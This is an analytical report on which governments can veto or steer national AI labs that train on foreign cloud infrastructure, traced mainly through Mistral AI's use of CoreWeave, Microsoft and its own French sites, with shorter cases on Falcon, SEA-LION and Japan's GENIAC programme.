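# National AI labs on foreign clouds: which state decides what they develop

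## Labs, cloud companies and the states behind them

In this report, a national AI lab is a company or institute that develops AI models and that people treat as its country's own, whether or not the state owns it. Many of these labs rent the machines on which they build their models, often from a foreign company, and often from a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run very large data centres and rent them out worldwide. A lab may therefore have its headquarters in one country and its machines in another, while the company running the machines answers to the government of a third. Which of these governments can decide what the lab develops matters in practice to any country that wants its own AI industry, and to any agreement between states to hold back AI development.

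Mistral AI, a company in Paris, develops language models. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, a marketing piece, quotes Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, as saying that its models were "trained 100%" on the machines of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out data centres built for AI. It does not specify which models he meant. In August 2024 CoreWeave arranged to install thousands of chips designed by Nvidia, also an American company, in a data centre in Falun, Sweden, owned by the Swedish company EcoDataCenter (EcoDataCenter, 2024). Mistral has told customers that its servers are in Sweden, without naming who runs them. It is plausible that Mistral uses the Falun machines, but this is not documented, because EcoDataCenter did not name Mistral as a user and CoreWeave has other sites in Europe. The case still works as an example because each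 of these arrangements is ordinary.

Suppose Mistral is about to start a large training run at EcoDataCenter in Sweden. France could forbid Mistral to begin. Sweden could order EcoDataCenter to cut the power. The United States could tell CoreWeave to close Mistral's account, if American law allows such an order. It could also stop Nvidia from shipping more chips, though that would do little to stop a run on chips already installed. Each of these governments therefore has a plausible way to stop the run, and none can make it go ahead if another objects.

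### Training, serving and the need for many chips

Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run AI models. To train a model, a program repeatedly passes a huge body of data through it and adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs improve. Serving, which specialists also call inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests.

Training a large AI model requires many chips working together. Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* (2023) that a single graphics processor from an ordinary high-end computer would need about 288 years to train ChatGPT. A thousand such chips would need about 105 days if they could share the work perfectly. Chips have improved since then, but models have also grown. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, cite estimates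 that the computing power behind leading models had been doubling about every six months.

When many chips work together, each typically handles a portion of the data or of the model, and they must all pool their results before any can take the next step. If the connections are slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle. A lab therefore can't gather a thousand chips from wherever they are free. It needs them close together on a very fast network. *Thousands of NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs Now Live at CoreWeave*, written by Buck for Nvidia, lists this among Mistral's requirements for a provider. The systems it describes join 72 chips in a rack so tightly that they operate in concert, and CoreWeave can connect such racks into clusters of up to 110,000 chips. At the time of the article, Mistral was receiving its first thousand chips.

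Few sites can offer this, even among those that advertise AI chips. People in the industry told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some hyperscaler sites have so few chips that a customer could train only models of limited size there in a reasonable time.

Serving a model is easier to spread out than training one, because a single copy runs on far fewer chips than its training took, and copies can sit in many places under many owners. Mistral AI reported in 2026 that most of its customers run its models inside their own data centres and cloud environments. A lab that publishes open weights, the model's parameters in a form that anyone with suitable machines can run, cannot take them back, and neither can its cloud company. A government therefore has to deal with only a small number of companies to prevent a new training run, but may have to deal with thousands to withdraw an existing model.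 Training and serving can still share machines. CoreWeave's software lets Mistral do both on the same cluster, so losing that cluster would interrupt Mistral's research and part of its business together.

### What a lab gets from a cloud company

Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish three sorts of large-scale provider: scientific supercomputing centres, which are mostly government-funded and mostly not designed for training AI; private clusters, which a company builds for itself or rents to another; and public clouds, which sell computing on demand to anyone. An operator is the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud service from it, and it may own neither the building nor the chips. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same definition in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, and they did not count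 companies that supplied only money or hardware. In Falun, EcoDataCenter, which looks after the site, and CoreWeave, which sells the computing, are both operators. CoreWeave matters more for a lab's training run, because it has the contract with the lab and can cut off the lab's access without affecting anyone else in the building.

In the loosest arrangement, a lab opens an account and pays by the hour for whatever chips are available. Either side can end the relationship almost at once, but the lab has no assurance that the chips will be there next month. One person Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought hyperscalers had been rather good at seeming "almost omnipotent" about availability.

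A lab planning a run of several weeks on thousands of chips will usually want reserved capacity instead. The lab agrees to pay for a set amount of compute over months or years, and the provider agrees to keep that amount available. Mistral AI, which recalls in *Mistral Compute* that chips were "expensive and scarce", has had its own contracts with CoreWeave since 2023. Buyers may even reserve machines that nobody has built yet. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five European organisations, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, reserved such capacity from Mistral in August 2026.

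Cloud credits are a balance that a provider gives or cheaply sells to a young company, which can spend it only on that provider's services. They cost the lab little at the start, but moving to another provider later costs more, because by then its engineers have fitted their software to one company's systems and the lab would lose any unspent credit.

Some providers also buy equity in the lab. Shares may bring a board seat, a right to information, or just a financial interest, so a stake's terms are a better guide to the provider's influence than its size. A provider can also fund a lab without acquiring more shares, as Microsoft agreed to do for Mistral's data-centre building, according to *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

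Finally, the provider may sell the lab's models to its own customers. Microsoft has offered Mistral Large on Azure, its cloud service, from several American locations and one in Sweden. Mistral AI's terms for such sales put the cloud company in charge of the model's availability and security, and its *Partner-served deployment terms* add that Mistral has no access to the infrastructure. If the provider removed the model from its catalogue, those customers would lose it there even if Mistral or the French government objected.

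Labs and cloud providers often bundle these arrangements. Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, announced in February 2024, combined compute for developing new models with a sales channel for them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues list "compute partnerships" between hyperscalers and several other developers, including Cohere in Canada and Stability AI in Britain. A bundle gives the provider more bargaining power, because a lab that also sells through its provider can lose customers as well as chips in a dispute.

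### Three levels of compute sovereignty, and a fourth candidate

Governments that worry about this dependence often speak of "compute sovereignty", and Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, tried to make the phrase measurable. They proposed asking about it at three levels:

1. how much AI compute a country has on its territory;
2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
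3. the nationality of the vendors whose chips power them.

They then applied the questions to nine large cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. They found 132 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres in one area) with AI chips, 26 of them in the United States, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. But American companies ran 87 of the 132, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. If sovereignty means having data centres at home run by a domestic provider, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified.

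These are counts of locations and do not reflect how many chips each one holds. They cover only the nine providers, which do not include CoreWeave, so the Falun cluster is not counted.

The scheme is also hard to apply to Falun. It points to Sweden on territory and the United States on chips, but gives no single answer on ownership, because the data centre is Swedish and the computing service inside it is American. The operator's nationality is a better guide than the building owner's to who can halt a training run. The useful terms are therefore the host state, where the data centre stands, and the provider's state, where the company operating the compute, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters.

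The host state, the cloud provider's state and the chip vendor's state each have a different kind of influence. The host state relies on the territorial principle, which lets a state exercise authority over conduct within its borders. The provider's state relies on the nationality principle, under which it may claim authority over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. The chip vendor's state mainly has influence over future supply, because it can hold up the next delivery. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, and the Netherlands, home of the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones, also have some of that influence.

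Hawkins and colleagues were asking who has compute, so they didn't need to include the nationality of the lab that uses it. A list of the states that decide what a lab develops must also include its home state, where it has its headquarters. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention authority over developers as one way a state can regulate AI without hosting any machines. France can give orders to Mistral's directors wherever the company rents its chips, whereas an American order to CoreWeave affects only what Mistral does with CoreWeave. France has less control if Mistral's staff and model files leave the country.

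A legal claim does not by itself give a state control, meaning the power to stop, permit or steer what a lab trains or serves.

Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim authority over one data centre, and that the practical effect of any claim depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Sweden has as clear a claim as a state can have over the building in Falun. The American claim depends on whether a statute applies to the case and whether the company obeys it.

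### What a restraint agreement would ask

In a restraint agreement, states promise not to develop or allow AI above some limit. The limit might be on compute per training run, which inspectors can observe and measure more easily than data or algorithms. A state that signed would have to keep both its own projects and the companies it has power over within the limit, but it is unclear which companies those are when labs rent their machines.

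Cloud operators could do much of the enforcing. Richardson and colleagues, building on earlier work by Heim and others, suggest that operators could keep records, check whether AI companies are honouring their commitments on compute use, and enforce rules. If the United States signed an international agreement, that agreement might then limit what Mistral trains on CoreWeave's machines, whether or not France signed too.

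If the United States signs and France refuses, the effect on Mistral depends on whether it needs American operators to train a large model. If it does, the agreement covers Mistral anyway and France's refusal changes little. If Mistral can train on its own machines, the agreement has a gap, and someone has to persuade France to sign. If France signs and the United States does not, Mistral is still bound, because France can order it to stop. But a state forgoes only development that it or its firms could otherwise have carried out. If Mistral could never have passed the limit without American consent, it is debatable how much France has forgone. An agreement that divides duties according to what each party gives up would have to settle that question.

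### Deciding and vetoing

Saying that the United States controls a French lab can mean two things. The stronger claim is that the cloud provider's state decides what the lab develops: which models it trains, how large they are, and what they are for. The weaker claim is that the provider's state can veto what the lab develops by having the operator refuse or withdraw the machines.

Mistral's case fits the weak claim much better. Renting chips from CoreWeave does not give American officials a say in which training data Mistral chooses or whether it publishes a model's weights. It is uncertain how much even the veto would constrain Mistral. Lacroix thought that doing without "that kind of infrastructure" would have delayed Mistral by "at least a few months", which is a setback but far from a prohibition. However, he was praising CoreWeave on its own website, and was probably comparing it with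 other machines Mistral could have rented. If every American operator refused at once, the delay could be much longer.

A government that can veto any training run can also influence what a lab develops. It can announce which runs it will permit and on what conditions, and a lab that has no alternative cloud provider may design its models to comply. To do this, the government has to know what the lab is training and have the legal power to set conditions as well as to forbid runs. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes most countries' position as "partial sovereignty" and expects the United States to stay closely tied to its allies' AI industries through chips, cloud services and models. This is evidence that the United States has leverage, but not that its government chooses the labs' projects.

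Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the packages Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others sell as "sovereign" increase domestic control over some things but often rearrange a customer's dependence, so the label alone doesn't settle which state has control. Changing the operator may do more. In February 2026, EcoDataCenter (2026) announced that Mistral would install its own compute at another of EcoDataCenter's Swedish sites, which keeps Sweden as the host state but removes the American cloud company from the arrangement.

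Judging a particular lab requires knowing who operates the machines it trains its models on and who operates those it serves them on, since these may be different companies. If a foreign operator can only switch the machines off, its government has at most a veto over the lab's work, but if the operator can also inspect the work and set conditions, its government could have a way to steer that work. The government's power also depends on what it can lawfully order the operator to do, and how quickly, and on whether the lab can leave. A lab that could move its training elsewhere within weeks is hardly subject to a veto, while one that would need two years is subject to it for about that long.

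## Finding out whose machines a lab uses: Mistral

A lab can switch providers between one model and the next, so tracing its machines means going model by model. Five questions cover the training of each:

1. Where did the lab train the model?
2. Who operated the site, and who sold the computing, if those were different companies?
3. Who owned the chips?
4. Who designed them?
5. Who paid?

The same questions apply to serving a model, but each may have several answers because copies of the model can run in many places at once.

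No single document covers all five. The lab's announcement of a model often gives the type of chip, and the acknowledgements may name the companies that ran the machines. Public supercomputing centres award machine time to applicants and usually publish the awards, which identify the site, the operator and the payer. Cloud companies' statements about their customers identify the operator, but they are advertising. Financing records are the best source on ownership and payment, because a bank that lends against chips needs to know how many there are and where, and the law firms on the deal often publish the main terms. The sources on serving are cloud catalogues, the lab's terms of service and its list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data.

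Labs leave a lot out, so it helps to mark each answer as documented, inferred or undisclosed. An answer is documented if the lab, its provider or its lender stated it about that particular model or site. It is inferred if it comes from matching separate statements, such as when a lab names a chip type and a provider says it supplied that lab with the same type in the same period.

### The first models, 2023

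Mistral raised €105 million in its first funding round in June 2023, according to its lawyers, Orrick (2026), and released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September. In the model's acknowledgements, Mistral thanked CoreWeave for "24/7 help in marshalling our cluster" and the operators of Leonardo for "their resources and help". Leonardo is a supercomputer in Bologna that the Italian consortium CINECA runs for EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. CoreWeave later said that quick access to a cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips was one reason Mistral could release the model within months of its founding.

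So Mistral's first model already involved an American operator and an Italian one. No one has disclosed how they divided the work. Leonardo could have hosted a large part of the training or just some early experiments, and Mistral's thanks would fit either. The allocation record would help, since it should give the number of hours awarded.

When Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, it thanked CoreWeave and the French cloud company Scaleway for technical support "as we trained our models". In its documentation, Scaleway describes the Instruct version of Mixtral as "trained on the Nabuchodonosor supercomputer". An Instruct version is a base model that has had a further, much shorter round of training to teach it to follow instructions, so Scaleway's supercomputer may have been used for all of the training or only for that last round.

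Either reading is hard to reconcile with Lacroix's remark that Mistral's models "were trained 100%" on CoreWeave's machines. CoreWeave's page puts "Our models" in square brackets, which means an editor substituted those words for whatever Lacroix actually said. He may have been talking about only one generation of models. The quotation is good evidence that CoreWeave was Mistral's main training provider, but not that it was the only one.

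By then, two US cloud companies had already arranged to offer Mistral's models. Microsoft added Mistral 7B to Azure's catalogue in November 2023, and the next month Google Cloud (2023) announced a non-exclusive agreement under which Mistral would distribute its models on Google's infrastructure. Both arrangements concern serving and are not evidence about training.

### Microsoft in 2024, and "available on Azure"

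In February 2024, Microsoft promised Mistral compute for training and running Mistral's flagship models. The deal also included a sales channel, and the two companies planned to explore building specialised models for selected customers, including European public bodies.

Microsoft also invested in Mistral. Thurrott's *Microsoft Partnership with Mistral AI Survives UK CMA Scrutiny* gives the amount as €15 million and notes that Microsoft did not disclose it at first. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* lists a convertible loan, which can turn into shares, among the partnership's terms. This is probably the same money. The sum was one seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first round. Britain's competition authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

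Thurrott also reported that Mistral was "adopting Microsoft Azure" to develop its next large language model. Microsoft wrote only that the partnership gave Mistral access to Azure's infrastructure and that Microsoft "will support" Mistral with it. Mistral may or may not have used that access to train models. The announcement also doesn't show where Mistral trained Mistral Large, the model released with it, because Mistral had finished training that model before the partnership became public. Neither company has disclosed whether Mistral ever trained a flagship model on Azure.

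The evidence from the following two years favours CoreWeave as the supplier of Mistral's training machines. After the H100 cluster, CoreWeave set up clusters for Mistral with later Nvidia products, the H200 and the GB200, and Mistral's training ran 2.5 times faster on the GB200 than on the H200. CoreWeave had a commercial reason to publicise this, but the claim is about specific machines, and Microsoft has published nothing comparable about Mistral's training.

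Selling Mistral's models on a cloud does not show that Mistral trained them there. On the day it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, Mistral (2025) listed the model as available from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Together AI and several other companies. People who conclude that Mistral trains on Azure have usually seen its models for sale there, but the same reasoning would imply that Mistral trained this one model on all of those companies' clouds.

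If Microsoft removed every Mistral model from Azure, Mistral would lose some sales, but a training run on CoreWeave's machines, or on Mistral's own, would continue.

### Mistral Large 3 and Large 4

Mistral disclosed more about Large 3 than about most of its models. It trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. Nvidia designed the chips, and its engineers helped make the model run efficiently. Mistral did not name the site, the operator, the owner of the chips or the source of the funding.

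The chip types make it reasonable to infer that Mistral trained Large 3 on CoreWeave's machines, which would make the United States the provider's state. CoreWeave supplied Mistral with H200 clusters in roughly the right period. Mistral probably didn't use its own planned machines for this run, because they were of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. However, another company could also have rented Mistral 3,000 H200s.

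Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 chips, but a compressed version runs on a single server with eight H100s or eight of the older A100s. Many companies have a server like that, so the serving questions will never have a complete answer for Large 3.

The training site of Mistral Large 4, the current flagship, is harder to trace and remains unconfirmed. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview of the model, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights followed on 29 October, after three more weeks of training that improved the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral has also said that it developed the model jointly with Nvidia. By the autumn of 2026 Mistral had its own large data centre in France as well as its relationship with CoreWeave,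 so either company, or both, could have hosted the run.

The most important gap in the record is where Mistral trained Large 4. If it used its own French data centre, it has already trained a flagship model without an American operator. If it used CoreWeave, it still only plans to become independent of American operators.

### Mistral's own sites

In June 2025, Mistral announced that it would build its own infrastructure, called Mistral Compute, to support its own work and rent machines to outside customers. It promised "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia said at the time that 18,000 were planned for the first phase. Mistral offered the service as an alternative for countries that did not want to depend on American or Chinese providers, while keeping its models on "all global cloud leaders".

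Mistral's first big site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In March 2026 seven banks lent $830 million for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there. Linklaters, the lenders' law firm, lists five French banks (Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis), Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG. Bpifrance is the French state's investment bank, so France has a financial interest in the machines as well as legal authority over the site.

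The loan is a limited recourse loan: the banks depend mainly on the project for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the rest of Mistral. Lenders on such terms usually take security over the equipment, and borrowers often put the equipment in a separate company. Linklaters doesn't say whether either was done here, so the chips' legal owner could be Mistral or a company it set up for the purpose. No American bank took part, and the loan would not help an American government stop a run at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

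Linklaters calls the site Mistral's data centre. Tech Jacks Solutions, a much weaker source, reports that the French firm Eclairion operates it. Both could be right if Eclairion looks after the building and Mistral runs the computing inside, much as EcoDataCenter and CoreWeave divide the work in Falun. The uncertainty matters less than it did in Falun, because Eclairion and Mistral are both French.

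Three further sites are at earlier stages:

- Les Ulis, also south of Paris, is a 10-megawatt data centre for serving models. According to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), Mistral planned to have it in full operation in the third quarter of 2026.
- Borlänge is the Swedish site at which Mistral will install its own compute, with an investment of €1.2 billion. EcoDataCenter will design, build and run the data centre, as Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre* reports. heise online's *European AI Autonomy* gives an initial capacity of 23 megawatts and a start in 2027.
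- Fouju, south-east of Paris, belongs to Campus AI, a joint venture that Mistral formed in May 2025 with Bpifrance, Nvidia and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). Mistral has secured 96 megawatts there, with an option to grow to 200, and expects service from early 2028, as La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports.

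At Fouju, Mistral will be a tenant of a company that it partly owns. The other owners include an Emirati fund and an American chip designer, so the building's owner has no single nationality. But France would have territorial authority whoever held the shares, because it is the host state.

### Announced capacity and running capacity

After a company announces a data centre, it still needs a power connection, money, a building and chips, and it issues a press release with a separate number for each. Only chips that are installed and running can train a model.

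Several of these numbers are for the campus at Fouju. RTE, the French grid operator, has contracted to supply the whole campus with 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). Mistral is one of the campus's users. In June 2026 the partners announced a goal of expanding Campus AI to as much as 3 gigawatts across France, with a second site that they had yet to choose (Gulf Today, 2026). That would be more than 60 times the capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel.

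Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. The sites it expects to have in service by then total 77 megawatts: 44 at Bruyères-le-Châtel, 10 at Les Ulis and the first 23 at Borlänge. Fouju's 96 megawatts would bring the total to 173, but only from early 2028. To meet the target on time, Mistral would have to enlarge these sites faster than it has announced or find 123 megawatts elsewhere. It may well do so, because it has raised a lot of money since setting the target. But the 200 megawatts is still only a target, and it is more than double what Mistral has documented for the end of 2027.

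Sources conflict even on how many chips the working site has. In June 2026 Nvidia wrote that Mistral's first deployment was "already operational" with 18,000 GB200 systems, but the loan covered 13,800 chips of a different type, the GB300. These could be two separate batches, or Nvidia's writer may have repeated a plan as fact, since Nvidia had said a year earlier that Mistral planned to install 18,000 chips. The loan figure deserves more weight because banks had money at stake, though it too describes what Mistral was going to buy.

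The reports also disagree about dates. According to Linklaters, the site was due to start operating in the second quarter of 2026. In May, w.media described a 40-megawatt training site there as already existing, but in June Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is building" a 44-megawatt data centre in the same place. Together, these reports make it very likely that Mistral had thousands of its own chips running in France by mid-2026, though the exact number is uncertain.

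### The July 2026 agreement

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral announced that Microsoft would become a large customer of the infrastructure Mistral was building. Their joint release describes a "multibillion-dollar agreement" under which Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, Vera Rubin, to its European capacity, and Microsoft commits to use part of that capacity (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft wants it for "AI development" and to deliver its own cloud and AI services, according to the companies' statement in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft Strikes 'Multi-billion Dollar' Deal for Mistral's AI Computing Power* (2026). Reuters reported that Azure customers will be able to build software on Mistral's data centres in France.

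The other half of the agreement concerns sales. Microsoft added two Mistral models, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and put Medium 3.5 into Copilot Studio, its tool for making AI assistants. Customers can also run Mistral's models on Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs in the customer's own building and can work without connecting to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies will look for customers together, and Microsoft will offer some of them Azure credits.

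*Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties* (Patience, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, notes that Microsoft still offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic and does not treat Mistral as the default choice for customers worried about sovereignty. It adds that customers could already run Medium 3.5 without Microsoft because the model has open weights. An offline version of OCR 4 is a bigger change because its weights are not open.

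The companies did not disclose the agreement's value or the amount of computing involved, which would show how much Mistral depends on it, as New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) noted. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, declined to give Reuters specifics. Patience reports that Microsoft tied its commitment to the production of Vera Rubin chips and did not sign a fixed multi-year contract. If so, a delay at Nvidia would also delay Mistral's income from the agreement. The companies also did not disclose whether Microsoft's staff will run its part of the machines or Mistral will run them for Microsoft.

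Reuters and The Next Web both reported in their headlines that Microsoft had agreed to "fund" Mistral's expansion, and Stanciuc wrote that Microsoft would "bankroll" it. New Vision described the deal as an infrastructure rental, which is closer to what the companies announced, since Microsoft is buying a service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the deal included no new stake, and the joint release describes no loan.

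The word "fund" has some basis, because a large advance order can serve some of the purposes of an investment. Banks lend more readily for a data centre that already has a paying customer, and Mistral told the AFP news agency that the agreement "gives us greater visibility to speed up the financing" of Mistral Compute. If Microsoft pays in advance, the arrangement comes close to a loan. But an investor normally gets shares and a lender gets a claim on assets if the borrower fails to pay, while a customer gets what its contract promises. Describing the July agreement as funding therefore suggests that Microsoft has rights over Mistral that neither company has announced.

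### August and September 2026

Three weeks later, in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, Mistral set out a plan to build up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030, about 23 times the 44 megawatts at Bruyères-le-Châtel. To pay for it, Mistral is asking large organisations to commit for several years in exchange for "European Compute Units", which they can spend on any Mistral Compute service. Their combined demand will help determine how much Mistral builds and where. The five organisations that reserved capacity in August were the first to join, and they make Microsoft a less dominant customer than it would otherwise be.

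According to the same announcement, customers of Mistral's own service can now choose whether their requests run in Europe or the United States, so the host state depends on the customer. Even for customers who choose Europe, Mistral allows limited transfers to sub-processors elsewhere.

In September Mistral raised €3 billion in equity at a valuation of about €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round with PSG Equity, an American investment firm that already held Mistral shares, and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that Microsoft did not take part (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). The round was 200 times the size of Microsoft's 2024 investment, so Microsoft's stake is now very small unless it has bought far more shares than anyone has reported.

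### Who held which layer, in 2024 and now

| Layer | 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training site | CoreWeave clusters; locations undisclosed | Bruyères-le-Châtel in France (documented); site for Large 4 unconfirmed |
| Operator of the computing | CoreWeave, American (documented); any training on Azure undisclosed | Mistral, French, at its own site; current use of CoreWeave undisclosed |
| Owner of the chips | Probably CoreWeave (inferred) | Mistral or a company set up for the loan (inferred) |
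| Designer of the chips | Nvidia, American | Nvidia, American |
| Source of the money | Mistral's investors, including €15 million from Microsoft | Seven banks, none American; investors led by Samsung; advance commitments from customers, including Microsoft |
| Serving | Mistral's own service, Azure, Google Cloud and others | Mistral's own service in Europe or the United States, Azure and others, and customers' own machines |
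| Microsoft's role | Provider, seller of Mistral's models, small investor | Customer for Mistral's computing, seller of its models, small investor |

The biggest change is in the second row. In 2024 an American company could have stopped Mistral's main training work by closing an account, but no American company is known to have that power at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The table can't show how much of Mistral's training has moved there, and Mistral could be using both its own machines and CoreWeave's.

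Nvidia's position has not weakened. It designs the chips at every site, holds shares in Mistral, co-owns Campus AI and worked on Large 4. It is now the American company involved in the most layers, although its influence is mainly over future deliveries.

Microsoft's new role as a customer gives it a different kind of influence over Mistral from the one it had as a provider, when it could have withdrawn the chips it supplied. If Microsoft left as a customer, Mistral would keep its chips and have more of them free for its own training, but it would lose the income it was counting on to pay for them.

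That loss could be severe. Bergqvist expected Mistral to reach $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. The value of the Microsoft agreement is secret, but if it were $3 billion over five years, Microsoft would be paying Mistral $600 million a year, equal to more than half of that expected revenue. A customer of that size can ask for lower prices, earlier delivery or a say in where the next site goes. Banks that lent on the strength of Microsoft's order would also want Mistral to keep Microsoft satisfied. Microsoft still sells Mistral's models too, so a quarrel could cost Mistral revenue from both the agreement and model sales.

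None of this lets Microsoft halt a training run on machines that Mistral operates, choose what Mistral trains or see the work. If the American government told Microsoft to stop buying, Mistral's expansion would slow and its finances would suffer, but a run already under way at Bruyères-le-Châtel could continue. If the contract's undisclosed terms give Microsoft first claim on the new Vera Rubin chips, however, Mistral may have to wait for machines in its own data centres, and Microsoft would have some influence over how large a model Mistral can train and when.

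## The same check for other European and Asian labs

Few national labs can raise billions of euros and build data centres, as Mistral has done. Most still depend on machines that another company runs, and the questions that traced Mistral's machines sort these labs into four groups:

- labs that train and serve their models on an American cloud;
- labs that train on domestic or state-funded machines but sell through an American cloud;
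- labs that are domestic throughout, except for their chips;
- state-backed labs with an American company inside the project.

A lab can change groups from one project to the next, as Sakana AI in Tokyo has done. Aleph Alpha in Germany no longer fits any group because it has stopped developing large language models.

### Training on an American cloud

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, built its Falcon models from scratch on Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to *Building national foundation models*, an AWS sales pitch to governments. In *Building foundation models on AWS*, Watanabe (2025), an AWS engineer, puts the training of Falcon-180B at 7.0 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 512 of Amazon's eight-chip servers running for 73 days. TII released this 180-billion-parameter model in 2023. The Falcon models it released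 in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters.

AWS does not name the data centre where TII trained Falcon, so the host state is undisclosed. The provider's state was the United States, and Amazon could have stopped the training run at any time. Amazon offers Falcon to its customers through two of its marketplaces, but it cannot block the model's use elsewhere because TII published the weights.

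AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. AWS describes SEA-LION as "trained entirely on AWS" and says the team finished a model with 3 billion parameters in three months, 60 percent faster than comparable projects that used their own hardware. AWS does not identify those projects. The model was also small, with one sixtieth as many parameters as Falcon-180B.

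For later versions, AI Singapore took open models trained by Google and the Chinese company Alibaba and adapted them to the region's languages. This costs much less than training from scratch. It also makes it less important who operates the lab's own machines, because most of the computing took place before the lab became involved. CSET describes Singapore's strategy as a deliberate mixture of American and Chinese technology. For a lab that works this way, the check must also cover who trained the model it started from. Google and Alibaba can decide not to publish their next models, although they have no veto over the ones they have already published.

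Japanese researchers took the same approach with Llama 3.3 Swallow, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Japanese text, using Amazon's cloud. HKU SPACE's *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow*, a copy of an AWS article, calls the result a "Japanese sovereign LLM". The base model, the cloud company and the chip designer were all American, so "sovereign" can only refer to the model's language and the team that made it.

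### What Japan bought for 8.4 billion yen

A government can also pay for its labs to use a foreign cloud, and Japan is the best documented case. In November 2023 the economy ministry, METI, invited developers to apply for help with computing costs. NEDO, a state agency, would buy capacity in bulk from Google Cloud, and outside experts would help choose the recipients, according to METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI Foundation* (2023). Small companies would receive a fixed sum, and large ones would receive half their costs.

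The following February the ministry set the aid at 8.4 billion yen, then about $57 million. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024) reported that seven organisations, including the University of Tokyo and Sakana, would use the machines "virtually for free". The programme was named GENIAC, and Microsoft joined Google as a supplier. METI's *Event Report* (2024) records that ten developers, rather than seven, presented their results in September 2024, so the 8.4 billion yen may not have been the full cost of the first round.

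The money bought six months of computing time on Google's and Microsoft's chips. At the end of it, Japan had the models and a group of engineers who had learned to train them. The start-up Stockmark had built a model with 100 billion parameters from scratch. Turing, which works on self-driving cars, had published a 73-billion-parameter model along with its data. The National Institute of Informatics had not finished its 172-billion-parameter model and told the meeting that training would continue after its time on Google's cloud ran out, so it needed other machines.

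Paying for computing gave Japan influence over the labs, because METI and NEDO decided which projects received it. Google and Microsoft both remained subject to American orders, and the payments gave Japan no authority over them. According to *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* ("Towards stronger generative AI development"), a set of slides by a METI official (Akimoto, 2025), the first round was meant to build up developers' basic skills. Later rounds favoured models for practical uses, such as drug discovery, driving and customer support. The American government may have had a veto over these projects, but the Japanese government did more to decide what they were.

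Japan had some public machines of its own. The Tokyo company ELYZA received 40 nodes (roughly 40 servers) of ABCI, a government supercomputer, for 70 days, according to ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*. That is 2,800 node-days, while Falcon-180B took about 37,000 server-days. ELYZA also took part in GENIAC's first round, so it used both a domestic public machine and a subsidised American cloud.

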